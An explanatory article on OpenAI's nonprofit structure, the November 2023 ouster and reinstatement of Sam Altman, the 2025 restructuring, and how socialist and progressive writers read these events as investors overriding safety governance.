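# Left readings of the OpenAI board crisis and nonprofit conversion

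## What was OpenAI's structure, and what happened to it between 2023 and 2026?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By November 2023 investors had committed billions of dollars to it, but a nonprofit board still controlled it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman (the "ouster"). Five days later Altman had the job back and most of the directors were leaving (the "reinstatement"). In October 2025 OpenAI completed a corporate restructuring, and its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

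Many socialist and progressive writers took these events as proof that investors override safety governance, meaning the boards, committees, rules and staff whose job is to put safety ahead of revenue. That claim can be called the investor-power reading. Testing it requires knowing who owned what, who had the right to dismiss whom, and who did what during five days in November.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

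Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other engineers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They did not want a commercial owner, particularly Google, to develop AGI first. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and the law ties its assets to a charitable purpose that state attorneys general can enforce in court. For OpenAI, those are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets.

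OpenAI's stated purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from lawyers, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, argues from this wording that building AGI is only the means OpenAI chose, and that the directors may not pursue it at the expense of the purpose. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI even promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it.

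OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations as a pure nonprofit, less than a third of it from Musk, and estimated that by 2019 it needed about $10 billion. So in March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of the sum invested, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

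Investors also accepted an operating agreement under which the company's duty to its mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Collins-Burke, 2025, *OpenAI's Fault Lines*).

Microsoft invested anyway, putting in $1 billion in 2019 and adding more later. By the time of the ouster, its pledges came to as much as $13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In return it got a share of future profits but, as the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out, no seat on the nonprofit's board. Its contract also gave it no rights to any AGI OpenAI might build, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

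No investor was entitled to a seat on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman told Congress in May 2023, "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders without equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

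### Five days in November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask for a video call the next day. That night, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), OpenAI lined up Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as the next chief executive.

The call took place around noon on Friday, San Francisco time. CNN (2023) reported that Sutskever had convened it and that most of the board attended. The directors told Altman he was fired, and within half an hour they told Brockman he was off the board. They wrote in the public statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that evening.

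On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the decision to a "breakdown in communication", as quoted in RTÉ's *Timeline*. Khosla Ventures, an early investor, said it wanted Altman back and would support him in whatever he did next. The press was already reporting that the board was considering whether to ask him to return.

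Altman spent Sunday negotiating in OpenAI's offices, wearing a guest badge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly mediated. Altman's reported demands, with a 5 p.m. deadline, included his old job and a board seat for Microsoft. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, was also trying to rehire him. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft. The company was also ready to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

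In a letter released on Monday, staff told the directors that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and demanded that all of them resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories said they would otherwise leave, and that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 signatures that morning. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed. Murati was among them, as was Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now wrote that he deeply regretted it.

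That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. Some investors were looking into legal action against the board, while others, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were trying to arrange Altman's return. Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures called on Shear to quit less than a day into the job. Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to establish what led to Altman's dismissal. Reuters' sources said the board had also approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about running OpenAI and merging the two firms.

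Talks went on through Tuesday. Just after 10 p.m. Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. It was already Wednesday 22 November on the US east coast, so some accounts date the reinstatement to the 21st and others to the 22nd. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, whom Fox Business' *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO* identified as the only member of the old board to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not, for the time being, regain their board seats.

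Altman formally returned on 29 November. In messages to staff that day, he and Taylor promised an independent review of the events and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also told Axios that the new board's "highest priority" was to look at changes in governance, including whether a nonprofit should keep controlling OpenAI.

### Later dates

- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes a plan to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work.
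- 5 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) reverses that part of the plan after talks with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit will keep control, but ordinary stock will replace capped returns.
- 28 October 2025: Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announces that the restructuring is complete. The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the company becomes OpenAI Group PBC.
- April and May 2026: Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI goes to trial in Oakland, California. On 18 May the judge dismisses the claims.

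Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he helped to fund. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding, so the ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial matters to the history of the ouster mainly as a source of evidence. Altman, Brockman and Nadella all testified, and Toner and McCauley told the jury about the decision to dismiss Altman.

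A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, they must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. As Ebrahim notes, the board decides how much weight each interest gets. A nonprofit's directors must put its charitable purpose first, and the attorney general can sue if they neglect it. According to Not for Private Gain, only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they balance these interests, and shareholders have a financial reason to favor returns over the public purpose.

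### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to appoint and dismiss directors or to stop a decision, while effective control is the ability to get one's way in practice, with or without that right. In an ordinary company, largely the same people usually hold both because investors also elect the board, but OpenAI's founders deliberately separated the two.

On the night of Monday 20 November 2023, nobody seriously disputed that the board had formal control of OpenAI. Its members had dismissed one chief executive and appointed two more in three days without asking an investor. The columnist Matt Levine wrote that day that "the board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", but that the investors had the money (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). He added that the directors could keep the legal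 entity for as long as they liked, but there would be little point if everyone had left to join Altman at Microsoft. Levine was describing a limit on the board's effective control, since it could not make 747 people work for the chief executive it named.

The directors agreed to a deal that handed formal control to a new board; no court order or shareholder vote removed them. Who had effective control that week is much harder to say. It could have been Microsoft, which had made the job offer, the staff, who had threatened to take it, or Altman, whom they proposed to follow. The investor-power reading depends on the answer being Microsoft, or something close to that.

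Formal control is also distinct from ownership, though commentary on the restructuring often confuses the two. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The power to choose directors does not depend on these shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. The Not for Private Gain campaign reads the final terms in much the same way, but notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors, unlike its right to appoint them, is not exclusive. Ebrahim concludes that the nonprofit's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which is a fair description of its share of the stock but not of its power over the board.

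### Left writers and safety insiders

In this comparison, a left writer is someone who professes socialist or progressive politics or who published the piece in question in an outlet that does. Reaching the same conclusion as a left writer is not enough. For example, Aspan wrote in Fortune on 21 November 2023, before the deal, that the nonprofit side was unlikely to win because it did not have the money. Many socialists would agree, but Fortune is a business magazine, and Aspan presents the argument as a plain observation about relations between donors and charities.

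The safety insiders are OpenAI's former directors and the current or former staff who worked on AI safety or spoke about it. They include Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, although Sutskever ended the week on the opposite side from the other two. Signing the staff letter does not make someone a safety insider, since nearly everyone at the company signed it.

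## What did socialist and progressive writers say Altman's return proved?

Many writers on the left took Altman's return as proof that no company can restrain the people who finance it, however carefully its founders write the rules. Most of them published within about two weeks of the ouster, in columns and newsletters, and nobody laid out the whole argument. Assembled from their essays, it has six steps:

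1. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive.
2. The board used that authority for its mission, because it thought Altman was putting growth ahead of safety.
3. People with money at stake reversed the decision within days.
4. Their money decided the outcome, and the merits of the board's case did not.
5. So OpenAI's structure could not bind capital.
6. So no voluntary structure can bind capital.

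"Capital" here means money invested for a return, and also the people and firms who control it. A voluntary structure is one a company sets up without being legally required to.

Steps 2 to 4 are claims about motives and causes. The last two are generalisations, first from one week to OpenAI's whole structure and then from OpenAI to every company. Only step 1 was beyond dispute, and Altman had advertised it himself. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) describes how he toured the world that year presenting the nonprofit board as a check on him. He told Bloomberg in June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the reinstatement Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, told Guest and Meaker that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". The board had in fact fired him, but Ord meant that the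 dismissal did not last, and the left essays tried to explain why.

### What the directors were trying to do

The directors had given almost no reasons for removing Altman, so writers had to guess. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary and prominent progressive, wrote in *What’s the real Frankenstein monster of AI?* that they had acted "presumably" out of fear that Altman was bending too far towards Microsoft's wish to make money. Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, argued in her Project Syndicate essay *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that most of the directors "apparently" saw a conflict between Altman's ambitions and OpenAI's mission. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in their Los Angeles Times essay *OpenAI’s drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence*, conceded that the truth might never come out, but thought the headlong rush to build more powerful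 models had most likely troubled the board.

The Marxist economist Michael Roberts, in *AI, open or closed?*, relied on a Financial Times account of two "tribes" inside OpenAI. Sutskever led the safety tribe, which wanted to release AI carefully, while the commercial tribe wanted to go faster. Roberts saw Altman's ouster as a win for the safety tribe. He also wrote that a separate AI chip business had already made Altman rich, but other writers that week reported only that Altman was trying to raise money for one.

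Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, said in *Sam Altman, Freed* that he did not believe "for a second" Lightcap's memo ruling out safety as the cause of Altman's firing. He thought the board might have feared Altman's appetite for growth. Will Dunn (2023), in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, asked the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who knew several of the directors. Marcus said the complaint about candour suggested that Altman had been planning some expansion without telling the board, which he thought more likely than a frightening new discovery. Some other left writers doubted that safety was at stake at all.

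In November 2023 these were sensible guesses. When a nonprofit that exists to keep commerce from running ahead of safety dismisses a very commercial chief executive, most people will assume it did so for that reason. But the guesses were based on the board's purpose, and no director had confirmed them. Step 2 was the weakest part of the argument from the start.

### How money was supposed to have won

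These writers agreed that Microsoft offered jobs, nearly all the staff threatened to take them, and the board gave way, but they differed over which part mattered most.

Pistor attributed Altman's return to Microsoft's offer to hire him and anyone who would join him. Microsoft had no formal control rights, but the offer put OpenAI's financial future at risk. She thought OpenAI's warnings to investors had not deterred Microsoft because it cared more about OpenAI's products and the people making them than about dividends. If she is right, the cap on investors' profits limited something Microsoft did not much want. She predicted that Microsoft would be "calling the shots" from then on, since Altman owed it his job, but she offered no evidence that it had yet given an order.

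In the New Statesman, a left-of-centre British weekly, Dunn compared the directors to clergy at a royal court. In his account, Thomas More was beheaded for putting God before Henry VIII, and OpenAI's directors likewise forgot that priests are there to anoint power, not to instruct it. He wrote that OpenAI's structure had given them "a power they would never really be able to exercise". The company had lost an estimated half a billion dollars or more the year before, and Microsoft was covering the costs. "The money was always going to win," Dunn concluded. The comparison leads him to misdescribe the board's job as deciding when a machine has become sentient. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which he quotes, concerns economically valuable work, not consciousness.

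Other writers argued that a company that needs billions of dollars' worth of computing to do its basic work will in practice answer to whoever supplies it, whatever its charter says. Gary Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quoted a commentator who called OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb" from 2019 onwards. By relying on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing, OpenAI had given Microsoft control that no document recorded. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, a business analysis written when Altman was set to join Microsoft, added that Microsoft already held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's work. With the staff coming too, one could argue that Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0".

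Zitron cited a report that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and that much of the total took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud computing. An investor can use the payments it has yet to make as leverage over a company. Zitron thought Microsoft might cut its losses and walk away, though he did not report that it had threatened to.

Reich argued that OpenAI's weakness was internal. He asked readers to design a safe AI company from scratch, and each step led to something OpenAI already had, from the nonprofit board to the cap on profits. He then asked how to stop greed from corrupting the directors and employees, and answered, "Well, you can't." OpenAI's staff owned stock, and a tender offer, in which employees sell their stakes to investors at a set price, was about to value the company at $80 billion to $90 billion. Reich was not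 surprised that almost all the employees signed the letter.

Roberts explained the same letter differently. He wrote that Altman was known for amassing power and had a "cult" following among the employees. Roberts, a Marxist, thus attributed the staff revolt to personal loyalty, while the progressive who wants to reconcile capitalism with the common good attributed it to money. Both motives could have been at work, but the difference matters for step 4. If the staff would have followed Altman without any stock to sell, then money did not cause the revolt, and Roberts' verdict that "profit comes first and last" has to rest on Microsoft's role. Neither writer had much evidence about what the staff wanted, which could settle the question.

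The angriest version appeared in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion essay that shares Zitron's argument and his term for growth at all costs, the "Rot Economy". It describes a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people who didn't like its personnel decisions" and names the investor Vinod Khosla as one of them. "Conspiracy" is a poor word for what happened. Khosla had publicly supported Altman, Microsoft had publicly announced its offer, and each could act in its own interest without conspiring.

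The essay is also inconsistent about Adam D'Angelo. It lists him as the one returning director, then says OpenAI had to oust "its entire board". It counts him among the capitalists who replaced the idealists, although he had held out with Toner and McCauley until the deal. Dividing the two boards into idealists and capitalists fails because it puts D'Angelo in both groups.

Acemoglu and Johnson, economists at MIT, blame something narrower than capitalism. They argue that the profit motive drives the recklessness, but that venture capital makes it much worse by sending the most money to whatever grows fastest, even at huge losses. They write that the logic of "the traditional capitalist market system" does not support this kind of funding. OpenAI did not need ordinary venture capitalists because it had Microsoft, whose executives spent the crisis trying to hire its staff and promising them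 unlimited money. Acemoglu and Johnson also blame a Silicon Valley creed that places little weight on social responsibility, citing the manifesto that the investor Marc Andreessen published that October. A reader could accept all of this and still think that companies financed differently might behave well.

### Verdicts from before the ending

Roberts and Zitron drew their conclusions before Altman got his job back. When Roberts wrote, Altman was joining Microsoft and OpenAI looked likely to follow "for a pittance". Zitron thought Altman might still return. He declared the board "proven to be entirely beholden to financial interests" even though it had just turned Altman down and appointed somebody else. Altman was reinstated two days later, and other writers drew the same conclusion from his return.

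That could mean the lesson was sound, since by Monday night the directors could either lose the staff to Microsoft or give the company back to Altman, and Microsoft would be content with either. It could also mean that some of the writers had decided beforehand and would have drawn the same lesson from any ending. But events could have proved the argument wrong, even if nobody spelled out how at the time. If most of the staff had stayed and worked under Emmett Shear while Altman went to Microsoft with a few colleagues, the board would have kept both its authority and its company, and investors would have lost.

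### A version that does without the safety motive

*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely, appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2024, after weeks of further reporting on Altman's firing. Lovely attributed the popular story, that safety-minded directors had fired Altman for commercialising too aggressively, largely to online rumours and anonymously sourced articles. The later reporting pointed to "a fundamental mistrust of Altman, not immediate concerns about AI safety". The Wall Street Journal, for instance, had found that the decision came from a slow loss of trust rather than any single incident.

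The word "immediate" matters because Lovely claims only that no particular danger from OpenAI's technology prompted the dismissal. Safety could still have been one of the things about which the directors no longer trusted Altman. Lovely also reports a dispute that involved both mistrust and safety. Weeks before the ouster, Altman allegedly used dishonest tactics to try to get Helen Toner off the board because she had co-written an academic paper that Altman considered critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

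He still concluded that "the money always wins", despite a structure that he said OpenAI's founders had designed to keep out the corrupting influence of profit-seeking. He noted that the ouster had disrupted a planned sale of employees' stock that valued the company at $86 billion. In his account, Altman and OpenAI's executives worked with Microsoft and the staff to engineer Altman's return. He therefore drops most of step 2 and keeps the other steps.

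The argument can still work because it depends less on a safety motive than the November essays assumed. A board that cannot keep out a chief executive it distrusts is unlikely to keep out one it considers dangerous. Mistrust may even be the more realistic test, because outside directors learn about risks mainly from the people who run the company. In its public statement, the board complained that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its ability to do its job.

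The weaker motive does make step 4 harder to support, however. Events can show that money beat the merits only if someone argued the merits, and the directors never gave the staff or the public a safety case to weigh against an $86 billion valuation. The week therefore shows that an unexplained dismissal could not survive a revolt by nearly everyone at the company. This is a narrower finding than that investors would defeat a board with a well-documented warning. Lovely himself remarked on how little the directors said.

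Lovely's own position may partly explain his care over motives. He had links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research, and disclosed a past grant from one of its funds. He wrote the piece partly to persuade socialists to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his own summary in Obsolete, he says the real divide is between people who want AI to be more profitable and people who want it to be more human. That puts safety researchers and critics of capitalism on the same side, and the essay ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity".

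### The same verdict outside the left

Lovely took the slogan "The money always wins" from The Atlantic, a mainstream American magazine, where Charlie Warzel had used it as a headline. Kottke, a long-running blog, quoted Warzel's description of the affair as "the triumph of a Bay Area operator and dealmaker over OpenAI's charter" and added its own summary: "The money won, full steam ahead." Aspan, in Fortune, thought it remarkable that the board had got as far as firing Altman.

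People who welcomed the result could accept most of the argument too. Zitron quotes Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who thought it "probably a mistake" that OpenAI did not exist to make money. Reich complained that the business press kept calling the nonprofit board "convoluted" and blaming it for holding Altman back. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 5 can conclude that companies should stop putting charities in charge or that companies should not control AI, and the steps do not favour either conclusion.

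The left essays add an explanation that applies beyond OpenAI. Aspan also generalised, but about philanthropy. She was writing about what happens to any organisation that depends on rich people's money, and her other examples were billionaires who had threatened to stop giving to universities over the universities' response to the war in Gaza. Pistor, Roberts and Lovely treated OpenAI as an example of how capitalism works, though not every writer went that far.

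| Writer | Why the board acted (step 2) | What overrode it (steps 3 and 4) | Where the lesson applies (steps 5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistor | Apparently, Altman's ambitions against the mission | Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and the staff | Company rules, and often states |
| Roberts | Altman's pursuit of profit | Microsoft's backing and Altman's following | AI development by capitalist companies |
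| Zitron | Unknown, perhaps growth or safety | Control of money and cloud computing | The technology industry |
| Reich | Presumably, profit ahead of safety | Microsoft's money and employees' stock | Private enterprise, perhaps government too |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | Most likely, the rush to build and sell | Microsoft's money and Altman's terms for returning | Silicon Valley's growth model |
| Dunn | Loyalty to the charter, details unknown | Microsoft's money and the staff's threat | Every AI company, short of state regulation |
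| Lovely | Mistrust of Altman | Altman, executives, Microsoft and staff together | AI under capitalism |

### From one company to capitalism

One failure cannot show that every structure of its kind will fail, so step 6 needs another premise. Reich supplies one by treating OpenAI as the best case. He argues that if "not even" a nonprofit board with capped profits can match the power of Big Tech and Wall Street, companies with weaker protections have no hope of doing so. This works only if OpenAI's protections were about as strong as such protections can be. They were strong on paper against outside investors, but weak against OpenAI's own employees, who held stock they were about to sell, and against its main supplier of computing, which was also the company those employees threatened to join. Another founder could change both arrangements, though doing so might ruin the company.

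Pistor argues that if states cannot protect their citizens from capital, a small nonprofit "never stood a chance". States created central banks that keep private banking alive, she writes, yet few states have been willing to bring finance back under control, and the next crisis will bring another bailout. She also cites BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Its chief executive predicted a "tectonic shift" towards sustainable investment in 2022, but the firm has since downgraded climate change to one risk factor among others.

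Pistor begins with the general rule, so OpenAI adds little support to it. The rule depends on the history of banking and the rest of her evidence, and her examples are all cases in which capital won. She also writes that capital "usually" wins, which is easier to defend than "always" but does not justify "never stood a chance".

Some nonprofits control large businesses without this kind of trouble. Aspan cites two examples from Felix Salmon of Axios, the clothing company Patagonia and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In both, a nonprofit funds its work with the company's profits, so their interests seldom conflict. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, might have had to order its company to earn less, or to stop. If these examples hold up, step 6 is false as it stands. But they are consistent with a narrower claim, that a voluntary structure will fail when the company depends on outside capital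 and the mission requires it to give up the returns investors expect.

That version fits the AI industry well, and several left essays argue for something close to it. In The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* (2023), Dwayne Monroe quotes Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, three critics of the industry, who argue that "there is no AI without Big Tech". With few exceptions, they write, new companies and research labs train their systems on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They considered Microsoft's new non-voting seat on OpenAI's board less important than its computing power, data and access to customers. Monroe compares the three companies to landlords who charge everyone else for access. This generalisation rests on a fact about the industry that anyone can check, and it would stop being true if labs found computing elsewhere.

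Competition is another reason to expect the same result at other companies. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted that good intentions matter much when the pressure to cut corners is so intense. An essay in The Guardian (2026), published during Musk's trial against OpenAI, makes the same argument about the whole field. It argues that if OpenAI lost its lead, a "barely distinguishable competitor" would take its place, and it counts Anthropic among the candidates despite its better reputation. On this view, it hardly matters who won in November 2023, because a rival would have gone ahead if the board had kept control of OpenAI and slowed it down. This argument may well be right, but the five days at OpenAI are not evidence for it.

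Lovely also discusses other labs. He points out that the three leading AI labs of the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all began as independent organisations with a mission and then took money from much larger companies or became part of one. DeepMind, which Google owns, had an ethics board whose members included Google's co-founder Larry Page and Toby Ord. It met once, in 2015. Two years later DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. According to New York Times reporting that Lovely cites, Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Stock played a part there too, but without a public fight or a vote. Two labs are a small sample, and Lovely says only that shareholder value "may" swallow Anthropic's mission. But the DeepMind episodes support the narrower claim better than more essays about OpenAI would.

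The writers also disagree about whether government can withstand the power of money. Dunn writes that only government regulation can control AI companies. Reich is unsure that a government open to corruption by big money would do better, and Roberts wants public ownership. If money defeats every rule, it will defeat regulation too, and Dunn does not explain why regulation should be an exception.

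The events suggest a reason. The directors had authority only within OpenAI, so Altman and his staff could escape it by moving to Microsoft. A law on AI development would have applied at Microsoft too, and they would have had to leave the country to escape it. Pistor's account of banking shows how this protection can fail, since governments hold back from controlling finance because they fear capital will go abroad.

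## Which left writers doubted that safety was what lost?

Several left writers doubted that the directors were defending something the public needed, whereas the essays that saw Altman's return as a defeat for safety assumed they were. The doubters thought the directors and Altman shared inflated beliefs about AI and belonged to the same small circle of people who control it, so it made little difference to everyone else which of them ran OpenAI. If the doubters were right, money may still have defeated the board, but the public lost little as a result.

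### A quarrel among believers

Jacobin's *OpenAI: Metaphysics in the C-Suite*, published soon after the reinstatement, gives the usual verdict that profit won out over safety, then questions it with "Or maybe safety did?" OpenAI still professed its original goal of saving humanity from the technology it was inventing, and both sides thought AGI was close. The day before he was fired, Altman said he had seen OpenAI's scientists push back "the veil of ignorance" four times, including once in the past few weeks. Sutskever, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and reportedly burned an effigy of an unaligned AI.

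In this account, the ouster came from a fight between Altman and Sutskever, and a feud between Altman and Toner may have set it off. The article is unsympathetic to the losing side. It calls Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Toner worked before Georgetown, a leading home of "pseudoscience fiction ideology". These details are good evidence that odd beliefs circulated at OpenAI, but they are not about the decision to fire Altman, and Toner's employment history is weak evidence of why she voted for it. OpenAI's goal did not change, but that does not suggest that safety won, since nobody had proposed dropping the goal.

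The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* came out while Altman still seemed headed to Microsoft. It calls his departure "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism". Altman believed in pushing ahead with AGI even though he had said it might bring on an apocalypse. His rivals "seem to belong to the more conservative camp", which feared that trying to build "God in a box" went too far. It says the actual dangers were already visible in call centres, algorithms that decide prisoners' parole, and chatbots that fill social networks with bad information.

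The article acknowledges that no outsider knew what Altman had concealed, and it mentions his reported attempts to raise money in the Middle East for a chip company as another possible cause. It credits the theory of a schism to "many tech observers" without naming any. But it treats the board more favorably than Jacobin did. It criticizes the industry for not asking whether something was wrong with its vision when a board challenged one of its heroes, which makes sense as a criticism only if the challenge deserved consideration.

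The political scientist Henry Farrell also compared the company to a religion, in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He had more evidence, quoting reporting that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and to the Rationalists, a related community that worries about AI destroying humanity. He also cited the Financial Times for the claim that the fight was over how quickly to commercialise AI. The directors' ties make a safety motive plausible, but no director had yet confirmed it.

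Kenan Malik (2023), in his column *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* for the British newspaper The Observer, cared less about what the directors believed than about the effect of such beliefs. He thought "dread" of AI seemed to have driven the attempt to remove Altman. His evidence was that researchers who feared the pace of development had left OpenAI two years earlier to found Anthropic, and that one of them later put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20 per cent. But those researchers no longer worked at OpenAI and had no vote on Altman's removal.

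Malik did not think the board deserved support, because exaggerated fear "poses its own dangers". Safety researchers propose to align AI with human values, but people disagree about values, and someone has to choose among them. He added that algorithms discriminate against minorities because they are already aligned with human values, having learned from the records of a society that discriminates. This is partly a play on words, and an alignment researcher would reply that copying what people have done differs from doing what they want. But the question of who chooses has no technical answer, and in November 2023 the people choosing were six directors and a few hundred engineers. Malik concluded that a powerful few already rule at the majority's expense, that AI helps them entrench themselves, and that it suits them to describe the danger as technological and in the future.

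### Two camps in one elite

Much of the press presented the crisis as a battle between "doomers", who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and "accelerationists", who want it built as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen liked this framing too. On the Saturday after the ouster, he posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism (Fortune, 2023).

Molly White, a writer known for criticizing the cryptocurrency business, rejected the framing in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She argued that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both assume superhuman AI is coming soon, and that both can justify almost anything their followers already want to do. Effective altruists can defend taking a very highly paid job at a harmful company by saying they will give the money away. Accelerationists can call any restraint on a product a threat to lives it might save. White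 wrote that talk of extinction or miracle cures also distracts people from underpaid "ghost labor", biased algorithms and artists' lost rights, which benefits anyone selling AI. She conceded that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of what they earn.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow took up White's argument in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. He wrote that on a graph of every position on AI, doomers and accelerationists would share the same spot, about a million miles from the people who worry about present harms. He objects to companies that treat people as instruments, not to AI as such, and praises a human rights group that used a language model to pull police officers' names out of wrongful conviction files. He also says that both camps plan to make money by selling AI to corporations. That fairly describes OpenAI and Anthropic, but the three outside directors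 held no equity in OpenAI, so the two camps differed in who stood to gain financially.

Better evidence for a single elite emerged in March 2024, after Musk first sued OpenAI and the company published some of its founders' old emails. In one, Sutskever told Musk that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, used the exchange to argue that the lawsuit was a power struggle within Silicon Valley. He named the underlying tactic the "Egbert manoeuvre", which means insisting that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control, so a select few must look after it. The name comes from a king in an H. G. Wells novel. In the novel, peace comes after an atomic war only under a world government that nobody voted for, and the king expects the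 governed to "show their consent by silence". Sutskever later defended keeping ChatGPT's workings secret, arguing that malicious people could misuse them. He was also one of the directors who fired Altman, so the emails link a member of the supposed safety faction to the secrecy Malik describes. They do not show what Toner or McCauley thought about openness.

White, Doctorow and Malik all argued that fears of superhuman AI are fantasy, and that the people who hold them share the interests of the people who don't. The first claim is harder to defend now. Doctorow called language models "spicy autocomplete", and Malik quoted an IBM scientist who did not expect AGI even in the lifetime of "your children's children". By April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding serious software flaws that the company withheld it from general release.

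The second claim does not depend on the first, and newer essays make it while taking the technology seriously. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (April 2026) still mocks the talk of superintelligence, but its main objection is to who holds power. Altman's "integrity-pilled opponents", among them Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, share his apocalyptic ideas, and together they all have almost exclusive control of very powerful technology. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. That was a safety decision, perhaps a good one, but The New Republic found it "deeply troubling" that one firm could make it alone.

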